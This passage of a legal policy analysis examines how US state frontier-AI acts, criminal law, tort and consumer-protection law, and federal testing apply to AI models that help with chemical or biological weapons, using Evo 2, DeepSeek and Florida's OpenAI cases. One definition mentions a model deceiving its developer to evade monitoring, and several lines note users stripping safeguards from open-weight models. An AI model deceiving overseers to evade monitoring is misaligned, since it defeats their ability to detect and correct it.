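### The compute threshold

The acts don't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, even if it can give dangerous help. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that this threshold matches the one in Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which has since been revoked. That order also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but none of the three states copied it.

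Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces a developer divides the data into, such as fragments of words or single letters of DNA. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The model performs about two to make a prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

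Evo 2, a biological model from the Arc Institute and its partners, is a good test case because its developers published the figures needed to estimate its training compute. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that the larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single DNA letter. The estimate is therefore 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly one forty-fifth of the threshold. Evo 2's unusual architecture makes the rule less exact, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 45 to change the result. The Arc Institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, called Evo 2 the largest AI model for biology to date, so other biological models of the time were presumably even further below the threshold. Evo 2 would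 have exceeded the 2023 order's biological threshold by a factor of 22.

Open-weight chatbots can also fall below the compute threshold. The Assembly committee listed R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among its examples of modern frontier models. DeepSeek built R1 on an earlier model, V3, and reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The further training that produced R1 would have had to increase that total thirtyfold to reach the threshold. R1 therefore almost certainly falls outside the statute's definition of a frontier model, although the committee called it one in the ordinary sense.

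Newer open-weight models may be much larger, but the estimate counts only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. The last two rows below are invented examples of models with a trillion parameters in total.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2, smaller version | 7 billion | 2.4 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
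| Evo 2, larger version | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3% |
| Example using 5% of its parameters | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 12% |
| Example using all its parameters | 1 trillion | 40 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | 240% |

The acts count the computing used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. They do not count the computing used to run the model. This matters for biology because Brixi and colleagues found that using more computing to search through Evo 2's possible outputs improved its designs.

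A developer does not have to disclose its training compute, even in the transparency report, which must give the model's release date and supported languages. If the company also keeps its parameter and token counts private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the law applies to its model.

Open-weight models have no special exemption. The acts define deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes publishing its weights. A large company that releases the weights of a model above the computing threshold therefore has the same duties as one that keeps its model on its own servers. Someone who downloads the model and changes it usually has none of these duties. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and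 modest fine-tuning uses far less. The Illinois wording is less explicit but probably leads to the same result. Trade associations asked California to state that the original developer is not responsible for copies that others have substantially modified, but the enacted text does not settle that question.

### Biological models and the "foundation model" test

A biological model trained with more than 10^26 operations might still not be covered, because a frontier model must also be a foundation model. All three acts define a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

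Evo 2 is probably among the biological models most likely to meet the legal test. Brixi and colleagues call it a "biological foundation model" and write that they prioritised generalist capabilities over specialised ones. Its training data come from all the major branches of life, and it can both predict the effects of mutations and generate sequences as long as a small bacterial genome. A court could still find that it fails the test because it is trained only on genetic sequences and generates only genetic sequences, a narrow range compared with a chatbot that writes essays and computer code. The developers' own label would be evidence but would not bind a judge. A tool that designs one family of proteins would almost certainly fail the test.

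The Assembly committee's analysis also justifies regulation partly with a kind of model that SB 53 does not regulate. Its main example of chemical danger is a drug-design system that researchers modified in 2022, which generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. SB 53 covers only models designed for general output, and this system was built to propose drug molecules.

Training data may matter more than size for such tools. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, and then confirmed that the model performed poorly on those viruses. Two models of the same size could therefore differ greatly in danger, depending on their training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that outsiders cannot easily judge a model trained on proprietary or state-controlled data.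 The three acts did not require the Evo 2 team to exclude the viruses and would not require the next team to do so.

California's whistleblower provisions are slightly broader than the rest of SB 53 because they cover catastrophic risk from any foundation model, regardless of its training compute. An employee responsible for safety at a frontier developer could warn the attorney general about a smaller biological model the company had also built, if it qualified as a foundation model. An employee at a company that builds only small models would have to rely on other laws.

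### Developers below the revenue line

Frontier developers must plan for weapons assistance by their models only if their gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. That total includes the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control. An earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million.

The acts classify developers by the previous year's revenue, so a fast-growing company can release a highly capable model before it counts as a large frontier developer. A startup that earned $50 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028 would become one only on 1 January 2029, even if it had released its most capable model in spring 2028.

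Until then, it has no duty under the acts to write a framework, assess catastrophic risk or summarise its internal use. It could release a frontier model without testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Its basic transparency report does not have to mention risk. It would also face no fine under the acts' main penalty sections for neglecting that report, failing to disclose a critical safety incident or making false statements about catastrophic risk. In California, however, a covered employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation.

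The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to this cutoff in their letter on the bill, which the Assembly committee reproduced. They argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk and not its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model. They could quote the governor's own expert group, Bommasani and colleagues, which had warned that thresholds based on a developer's characteristics "may inadvertently ignore key players". The signatories also complained that the bill's penalties were too steep, so they were not campaigning for strict regulation. Their point about size is still sound, because the harm a model can do does not depend on its developer's revenue.

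Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. That may be true of most startups, but few of them will train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue threshold affects only companies that have already trained such a model, and they have a weak case for an exemption.

### Incidents that wait for harm

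The acts require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if death or bodily injury results. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Only the fourth can apply before anyone has suffered harm, and it does not cover a user who deceives the model.

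If a group stole a model's weights for weapons work, the developer would therefore have no duty under these provisions to report the theft until somebody was hurt. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* traces the injury requirement for stolen weights and loss of control to the bill's final amendments. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois speed up reports but do not make a failed plot a reportable incident.

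An attorney general could still use one passage in the legislative record to argue that a finished weapon is already a harm under SB 53. The Assembly committee told legislators that developers would have to notify the police immediately of critical incidents, and gave as an example "the detection that their model helped develop a bioweapon". The attorney general could add that SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally. The rule requiring disclosure within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death is also easier to explain if some incidents happen before anyone dies.

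The argument has some merit but is probably wrong. The 24-hour rule would still have a use if the argument failed, for example when a released pathogen has made some people ill and threatens others. According to the committee's own list of amendments, legislators had just limited certain incidents to those that "actually result in harm". A court would also start with the enacted words, which refer to harm that results from a risk, and a stored weapon has not hurt anyone. The passage would help the state most if police found a completed weapon. If police made an arrest at the planning stage, the model would not yet have "helped develop a bioweapon" in any ordinary sense, and the developer would have nothing to report even on the committee's view.

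### Why legislators drew the lines here

In the findings at the start of SB 53, the California Legislature said it wanted to alert policymakers to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Legislators therefore left these models out deliberately, choosing to wait before regulating them.

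When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that "smaller, specialized models" might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. Biological models fit that description well, but SB 53, which he signed the following year, leaves them out.

A compute threshold is practical because a company can work out before training whether its model will cross it. A legal test based on dangerous capabilities would require the company to build and test a model before it knew whether the law applied. For general chatbots, compute is also a reasonable guide to which models are the most capable at a given moment. It becomes less reliable over time because, as the Assembly committee acknowledged, developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Compute was never a good guide to the danger of biological models, which depends heavily on their data and purpose.

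According to Bommasani and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations, but also lets the regulator consider other evidence, such as a model's number of users and its results on capability tests. Evo 2 falls below that threshold too, so lowering the states' threshold tenfold would not have covered it.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which set the law's thresholds. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust its coverage by regulation, but the department can only advise, and legislators would have to pass any change. The department must also keep the definition of a frontier model focused on foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence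 development", which favors the largest systems and excludes small biological models, however dangerous they may be. The review need not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk, foundation model or critical safety incident. The yearly reports in New York and Illinois can recommend changes to any part of their acts, but the first are not due until 2028 and 2029.

### The four test cases under these definitions

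The arrested novice used a large company's chatbot, so if that chatbot is a frontier model, the acts cover both the model and its developer. The company's planning duties do not depend on the novice's target. Even if the novice planned to poison a dozen colleagues, the company had to consider what a more ambitious person could do with the same capability. The company could try to show that the chatbot supplied only public information, and its logs would help to settle that. If the logs show that the chatbot corrected the novice's particular mistakes step by step, the exclusion for public information probably does not apply. But if the arrest comes before any harm, the event is almost certainly not a critical safety incident.

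When someone runs an open-weight model at home, the developer's legal duties depend on the model's training compute and the developer's revenue, which the user may not know. If the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, none of the three acts imposes any duty on its developer for that model. If it took more and the developer's revenue is below $500 million, the developer owes the basic report and the other duties that carry no fine. Only a developer above both thresholds must have a framework, and it would have to assess the risk before release because it cannot monitor use on other people's computers. A later attack might be reportable, but the developer would probably learn of it from the news and might never find out that its model was involved.

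These laws are least likely to apply when someone uses a biological model. The model is probably far below the compute threshold and may not be a foundation model, and a university laboratory is unlikely to be a large frontier developer. New York also expressly exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they carry out academic research on AI models. Illinois excludes from deployment any release made mainly for "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model itself, while the other two states mention only development and evaluation. Removing one of these obstacles would still leave the others. If the person reached the biological tool through a frontier chatbot that planned the work, the chatbot's developer could be responsible for assessing that risk, but the laboratory that made the tool would still have no obligations under these laws.

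Whether the user is abroad makes little difference under the acts' definitions. None of the acts requires the 50 victims to be in the United States, so a developer that considered only American users would have an incomplete framework. As written, the acts could also make a mass-casualty attack overseas a reportable incident. New York limits its act to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, but a nationwide chatbot meets that condition wherever the user is. Enforcement is harder when a foreign company publishes the weights of a frontier model and someone in California downloads them. SB 53 applies to any "person" who trains such a model, not just American companies, but an attorney general would still need a court with jurisdiction over the company and a way to collect the fine.

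## State criminal law, lawsuits and consumer protection

The three AI acts leave out small developers, most biological models and attacks that hurt fewer than 50 people. General state law has none of these limits. A prosecutor can bring charges over a poison meant for one person, and a jury can find a two-person startup negligent. However, serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, an injury lawsuit requires an injury, and consumer protection law mostly covers how a company treats its customers.

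### Weapons crimes in California and New York

California's crimes involving weapons of mass destruction are in sections 11415 to 11419 of its Penal Code. Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023) defines these weapons to include chemical warfare agents, weaponised biological agents and certain restricted biological agents. Under the text FindLaw publishes, releasing an ordinary industrial chemical to hurt people also counts as using such a weapon. The law exempts people and institutions doing scientific or public health research if they have registered with the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention where required.

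New York's offences, in article 490 of its Penal Law, depend more heavily on intent. Third-degree possession requires only one intended victim, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, Penal Law*. Second-degree possession requires an intent to kill or seriously injure more than two people, or to hurt someone in order to intimidate the public or influence a government, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Penal Law Section 490.40*.

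| Offence | Conduct | State of mind named in the statute | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 11418(a) | Possessing, developing, making, transferring or acquiring a weapon of mass destruction without lawful authority | None | 4, 8 or 12 years |
| California, section 11418(b) | Using one against a person in a form that may cause widespread, disabling illness or injury | None | Life |
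| New York, section 490.37 | Possessing a listed chemical or biological agent | Circumstances that show an intent to kill or seriously injure someone | Class C felony |
| New York, section 490.50 | Releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Intent to kill or seriously injure someone, and to intimidate the public or influence a government | Class A-II felony |
| New York, section 490.55 (one of several forms) | Releasing a listed biological agent and so killing or seriously injuring someone | Intent to kill or seriously injure someone | Class A-I felony |

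Explaining how to make a weapon is not itself one of these offences. California punishes anyone who "transfers" a weapon, but a developer whose chatbot only gives instructions has not handed over a chemical agent. New York also makes it a felony to provide support for an act of terrorism, but only if the provider intends it for that purpose. To convict a developer of a weapons crime, a prosecutor would therefore normally have to show that it was an accomplice to the user's crime.

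### Why a developer is rarely an accomplice

Someone who helps another person commit a crime can share the blame for it as an accomplice. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for practising lawyers, aiding and abetting generally requires deliberate help that is intended to make the crime succeed. A company that does not know a user is planning an attack cannot have intended the attack to succeed.

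Even a developer that knows a user is planning a crime may not be guilty of helping. *Who's guilty when AI helps kill?* (Sheppard, 2026) applies a 1967 California case, *People v. Lauria*, to AI developers. Lauria ran a telephone answering service and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. He charged them the same as everyone else and gave them no special help, and the court held that he was not guilty. Sheppard, a criminal defence specialist, expects developers to make the same argument.

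But *Lauria* was about a misdemeanour. The court suggested that the operator of an answering service who knew that a customer was using it to collect a ransom might be guilty because of that knowledge alone. Making a biological weapon is at least as serious as kidnapping. If a safety reviewer read a flagged conversation, understood that the user was trying to make a nerve agent, and left the account open to avoid paperwork, a California prosecutor would have a plausible case. The case would be much weaker if an automated filter had flagged the conversation but nobody had read it, unless the company had deliberately ensured that nobody would, because courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

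New York has a lesser crime, criminal facilitation, that does not require a shared purpose. It covers someone who believes they are probably helping a person who intends to commit a crime, if the help contributes to a felony. The belief still has to be about a person, and a developer that thinks a few of its users are probably dangerous does not obviously hold that belief about any one of them.

Two federal prosecutions illustrate the kind of evidence that can show purpose. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution ads to get them past moderation, and courts convicted several of its executives. Prosecutors charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. Just Security attributes the different outcomes to how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals,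 and whether the company had built its business around them.

A chatbot that corrects a novice's mistakes gives very detailed help, which seems to count against its developer. On the other two points, the developer resembles FedEx because it offers the same product to everyone, most of whom use it lawfully, and has usually spent money trying to stop the conduct in question. The developer also differs from Backpage, whose help came from employees who knew what they were editing.

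Prosecutors could avoid having to prove purpose by charging recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a serious risk. The relevant crime would usually be a form of homicide, which requires a death. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company. California convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour, following about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. The California Supreme Court held that implied malice, the state of mind required for murder in that case, requires awareness that one's conduct endangers another person's life.

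A system card that describes how much a model could help a novice is evidence that the developer knew of the risk, but the safeguards described in the same card are evidence that the developer did not ignore it. A developer that switched off its biology filter to keep customers, despite written objections from its safety staff, would look more like Knoller than one whose filter someone defeated.

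### Florida's criminal investigation of OpenAI

Florida is now applying the accomplice theory to an AI company. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and injured at least five others. A year later the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. He said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when to go to campus to find more people, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

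Florida holds anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime equally responsible for it if someone commits or attempts it. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors have to show that someone who built or ran it had the mental state the crime requires. They subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, its policies on reporting crimes to the police, its organisation charts and a list of staff who work on ChatGPT.

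Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, think the prosecutors are looking for a record of internal warnings followed by decisions to proceed anyway. They compare the investigation with a New Mexico case in which a jury found Meta liable over harm to children, after seeing evidence that the company knew of specific dangers and misrepresented its products' safety. That case was civil, with a lower standard of proof than a criminal case, and the internal warnings at Meta concerned harm already happening on its platforms.

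Uthmeier's office said in June that the investigation was continuing, and no charging decision appears to have followed. In September Uthmeier said he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). A prosecutor who was confident that existing law covered OpenAI would have less reason to ask for a new offence, although Uthmeier may only want an easier route to a conviction.

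The danger is easier to foresee with weapons assistance than in the gunman's case. Much of what he allegedly asked for was ordinary information about firearms and a student building, which many people request for innocent reasons. Detailed help with a nerve agent has fewer innocent explanations, and the leading companies have already identified it as something their models should refuse. But that does not make any employee more likely to have wanted the crime to happen, and if the companies' filters were running, their lawyers would cite them as proof that employees wanted to prevent it.

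### The civil suit and the elements of negligence

Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. It covers suicides and children's privacy as well as the shooting. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal privacy law, but the federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

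On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It argued that the defendants had "publicly endorsed" such an order by calling for AI development to slow down (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion. The case so far consists of allegations, but the negligence counts are a useful guide to what anyone suing over weapons assistance would have to prove.

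The state alleges that OpenAI had a duty to take all reasonable precautions to make ChatGPT safe. People who create a danger generally owe a duty of care to anyone they might foreseeably hurt, but they generally have no duty to control what a stranger does. A developer would argue that the weapon-maker is a stranger, and an injured person would answer that the developer's own product helped the weapon-maker. Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* treats the duty to identify likely misuse as one of the core unsettled issues in these cases.

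To prove **breach**, the injured person must show that the developer took less care than a reasonably careful one would have. In its suit against OpenAI, Florida alleges unsafe design, inadequate testing and a failure to warn. Other companies' published frameworks would help show what reasonable care involves. Breach is easier to prove against a developer that released a highly capable model with no filter than against one whose tested filter failed once. Florida's separate claim of gross negligence goes further, alleging conscious disregard for life, based partly on the allegation that OpenAI ignored its own scientists' advice.

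To prove causation, an injured person must show that the developer's carelessness contributed to the injury. If the attacker was a trained chemist who would have succeeded anyway, the claim probably fails. The injured person would therefore need evidence of what this attacker could have done without the model, which is the uplift question applied to one individual. Chat logs could help, especially if they recorded weeks of failure before the model identified the mistake.

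**Damage.** Somebody must have suffered a loss that the law recognises, normally physical injury, death or damage to property. Fear of an attack that never happened is rarely enough.

### The user's intervening crime

A developer whose carelessness contributed to an injury can still argue that the attacker's crime relieves it of liability, and courts often accept this argument. For example, a hardware shop that carelessly leaves a side door open is not normally liable if someone steals a hammer and commits a murder with it.

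However, under the American Law Institute's Restatement of Torts, which many courts follow, a crime does not break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime was one of the things that made the conduct careless. A biology filter exists only to stop people from misusing the model. If a developer carelessly omits the filter and a user then makes a weapon, the crime is what the filter should have prevented. This seems to be the injured person's best argument, and it is stronger for weapons than for the Florida gunman's alleged questions about when the student union was busiest. It does not resolve the earlier question of whether the developer owed a duty at all.

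### Product liability

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the care its maker took. Florida uses two common tests for a defective design. A product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits, often because the maker could have adopted a safer design. In a weapons case, the safer design would be the same model with a working filter, and a competitor's filter would be evidence that one was feasible. The developer could reply that filters make a model less useful, and cite Anthropic's admission that its safeguards had made Fable 5 unusable for professional biologists.

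Florida also alleges failure to warn. That claim fits addiction or medical advice much better than weapons assistance, because warning would-be poisoners that the chatbot might help with poisons would not protect anyone.

A developer may first argue that a chatbot's answers are not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case about an encyclopaedia of mushrooms, a federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a book, although two readers who relied on it had needed liver transplants. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, to the extent that they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. Weapons assistance has elements of both cases. The information is the dangerous part, but the missing or broken filter is a design choice, so a plaintiff would do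 better to base the claim on the filter.

OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence in a separate suit by the widow of a man killed in the Florida shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence raises the separate question of whether the Constitution protects a model's output.

### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for information that someone else provides, so an injured person usually cannot sue a social network over a user's post. It does not protect a company that is "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the information.

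The argument against applying Section 230 to chatbots is that no third party wrote the answer. The user typed a question, and the developer's model composed a reply that may be new. On that view, the developer at least helped to create the information, which is enough to lose the protection.

Developers have a reasonable argument that Section 230 protects them, because a model learns from text that other people wrote and responds to a prompt that the user chose, and courts have protected neutral tools that sort or display other people's material. The argument is strongest when a chatbot repeats a passage from a web page it found, but it is weak when the model works out why a particular user's attempt failed. Weapons assistance that gives real uplift is mostly of the second kind, so Section 230 is least likely to protect the answers that help a user most. Until appellate courts settle the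 question, however, developers can raise this defense early and try to end a case before they have to hand over documents.

Section 230 makes an exception for federal criminal law but overrides state laws that are inconsistent with it. If it did cover a model's output, which is disputed, a developer could invoke it against a state prosecution or an attorney general's suit as well as a private lawsuit.

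### Deceptive and unfair practices

Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces a similar federal one. Florida's law defines deception as a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. The state's attorney general can seek an injunction and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, including violations where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive.

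A frontier developer could violate the AI acts by advertising a biology filter that its own tests show fails. Under deceptive-practices law, an attorney general could sue any developer over such a claim before anyone was hurt, regardless of the developer's size or the computing power used to train its model. The state would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead ordinary customers about something that mattered to them, and customers who use the model for tasks such as writing emails might not care about a biology filter.

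A state has a harder consumer protection case against a company that makes no safety claims. It could argue that silence about a known danger is a deceptive omission, or that releasing the model was unfair regardless of what the company said. Florida courts ask whether an unfair practice causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. But the customer in a weapons case is the person making the weapon, who received what they asked for, and the people in danger may never have used the product. In its complaint, Florida tries to address this by alleging harm to "innocent bystanders" as well as consumers. Its public nuisance claim, which concerns harm to the community, may cover bystanders better. Both theories would extend laws that legislators wrote to address other problems.

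These laws also let attorneys general investigate. Alabama has no frontier AI act, but its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain test results and internal warnings that a published framework omits.

### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The definition listed harm from a CBRN weapon first. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the bill in February 2026. It was separate from the similarly named SB 315, which Illinois adopted that summer.

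To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It could skip both documents for a model it did not reasonably expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The law would have lapsed once the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

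In effect, the bill would have removed ordinary negligence claims for the worst disasters. Developers would have written their own protocols, so a weak protocol could have earned the same protection as a strong one. The bill also required compliance only "prior to the release", so a company that stopped monitoring for weapons requests a month after launch could have kept its protection unless the lapse was reckless. Because the protection began at 100 casualties, victims could still have sued for negligence over an attack that injured 99 people, but not over a slightly larger one.

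There is a case for limiting developers' liability, because one successful attack could produce claims larger than most developers could pay, and a company that knows what the law requires may invest more in meeting it. These reasons support a protection that depends on good safeguards, but SB 3444 mainly required documents. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which leaves developers' duties under other laws intact.

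### The arrested novice and the home user

If police arrest the novice before any harm occurs, the novice faces the most serious consequences. Under California law, a person who "develops" a weapon may be guilty before finishing it. New York's possession offences require having an agent or a weapon, so a novice arrested at the planning stage would probably face a charge of attempt, and only if they had come close enough to succeeding. The company is almost certainly not an accomplice unless someone there understood the conversation and let it continue.

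Because there is no injury to sue over, any case would have to come from the attorney general, who could compare the chat logs with the company's public claims about its filters. If the company had said its safeguards were imperfect, the attorney general may have no case.

The developer of the home user's model is even further from criminal liability, because it never saw the user's questions. If an attack followed, an injured person could argue that releasing the model without testing it for weapons assistance was careless, and low revenue would not exempt the developer from that claim. Section 230 would be a weak defence, because the developer was not operating an online service when the model wrote its answer on the user's computer.

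Proving the claim would be the greater difficulty. Investigators would have to recover the conversation from the user's machine and show which model produced it. If the user had removed the model's safeguards, the developer would argue that the product had changed after its release. The injured person could answer that the change was foreseeable, because people routinely remove safeguards from open-weight models. Even if the claim succeeded, the injured person might recover little from a small developer with few assets.

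Consumer protection law could apply earlier. Florida's definition of trade includes distributing a thing of value "by sale, rental, or otherwise", which may well cover a free download. If the developer's web page called the model safe when the developer's own tests had found otherwise, an attorney general could sue over the statement. A court could order the developer to correct the page or stop distributing the model, but neither order would remove copies people had already downloaded.

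## Federal AI policy in force: executive orders and voluntary testing

Federal policy on weapons assistance by AI models relies mostly on voluntary action by developers. No federal AI rule now requires developers to test whether their models help with biological or chemical weapons, or to install filters on models that do. An earlier rule required developers to report the results of such tests, but it was in force only from October 2023 to January 2025.

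| Federal measure | Does it cover weapons assistance? | Does it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Yes, through reports of test results | It did until January 2025 |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | No |
| Testing agreements with CAISI | Yes | No company has to sign one |
| Executive order of 2 June 2026 | No, it concerns hacking | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | No |
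| Incident-reporting mandate, October 2026 | Unclear | Officials say so but have named no penalty |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Only through deceptive or unfair business practices | Yes |

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required companies training the largest models to report to the Commerce Department on their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued standards for those tests, companies had to include any results on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

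The order could bind private companies because it relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president certain powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalised it.

Like the state acts, the order required disclosure and did not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. It covered more biological models than the state acts do, including Evo 2, because it set a lower computing threshold for them. But the disclosure duty applied to "companies", and a nonprofit such as the Arc Institute might have argued that it wasn't one.

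President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty ended with it because Congress had never written that duty into law.

### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

The White House released America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls it a "policy roadmap" for winning the AI race. That fairly describes its legal status because the plan recommends work to federal agencies and imposes no requirements on developers.

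The plan acknowledges that AI could give malicious people new ways to make pathogens. Its main response is to control materials by requiring federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with national security agencies to evaluate frontier models for risks that include chemical and biological weapons. It does not recommend requiring developers to submit models for evaluation or to withhold a model after a bad result.

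Focusing on materials makes sense if laboratory work stops most novices. But nerve agents require no DNA, so DNA screening does not prevent anyone from making them, and the plan includes little besides the evaluations to address chemical weapons.

### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a measurement agency inside the Commerce Department. It has no regulatory powers and tests unreleased models only when their developers agree. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. CAISI can download and test open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's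 models in 2025.

Developers that have signed agreements give CAISI access to their models before release, and CAISI may continue testing afterwards. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This is probably the most useful term in the agreements for assessing weapons assistance, because a model with its safeguards on may refuse every question, which shows that the refusals work but not what a user could learn by getting around them.

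When the Commerce Department gave CAISI its present name in June 2025, it told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks, and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These priorities do not guarantee that every model gets a thorough test in all three areas.

The public sees only some of the results. In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which included biology tests. CAISI has no obligation to publish, and it has good reason to withhold weapons results, which could help an attacker choose a model. When results are withheld, customers and state officials have to rely on the developer's own summary, which under SB 53 need not include what outside evaluators found.

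If a model does badly in testing, CAISI can tell the developer, who can add a filter, delay the release or disagree. CAISI cannot block the release or fine anyone, but it can warn other parts of the government that have stronger powers. Those powers can work quickly, as the export directive that interrupted access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed.

A bad result would also weaken the developer's legal position, because the company could no longer plausibly say that it was unaware of the danger. A company that called its model safe a week after federal testers had reported otherwise would struggle to use the good-faith exception in the state acts. Injured people could try to obtain the result as evidence of carelessness. This exposure is useful to regulators and plaintiffs, but it also gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to advise against testing, which a company can legally avoid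 by never signing an agreement.

### The June 2026 order on frontier models

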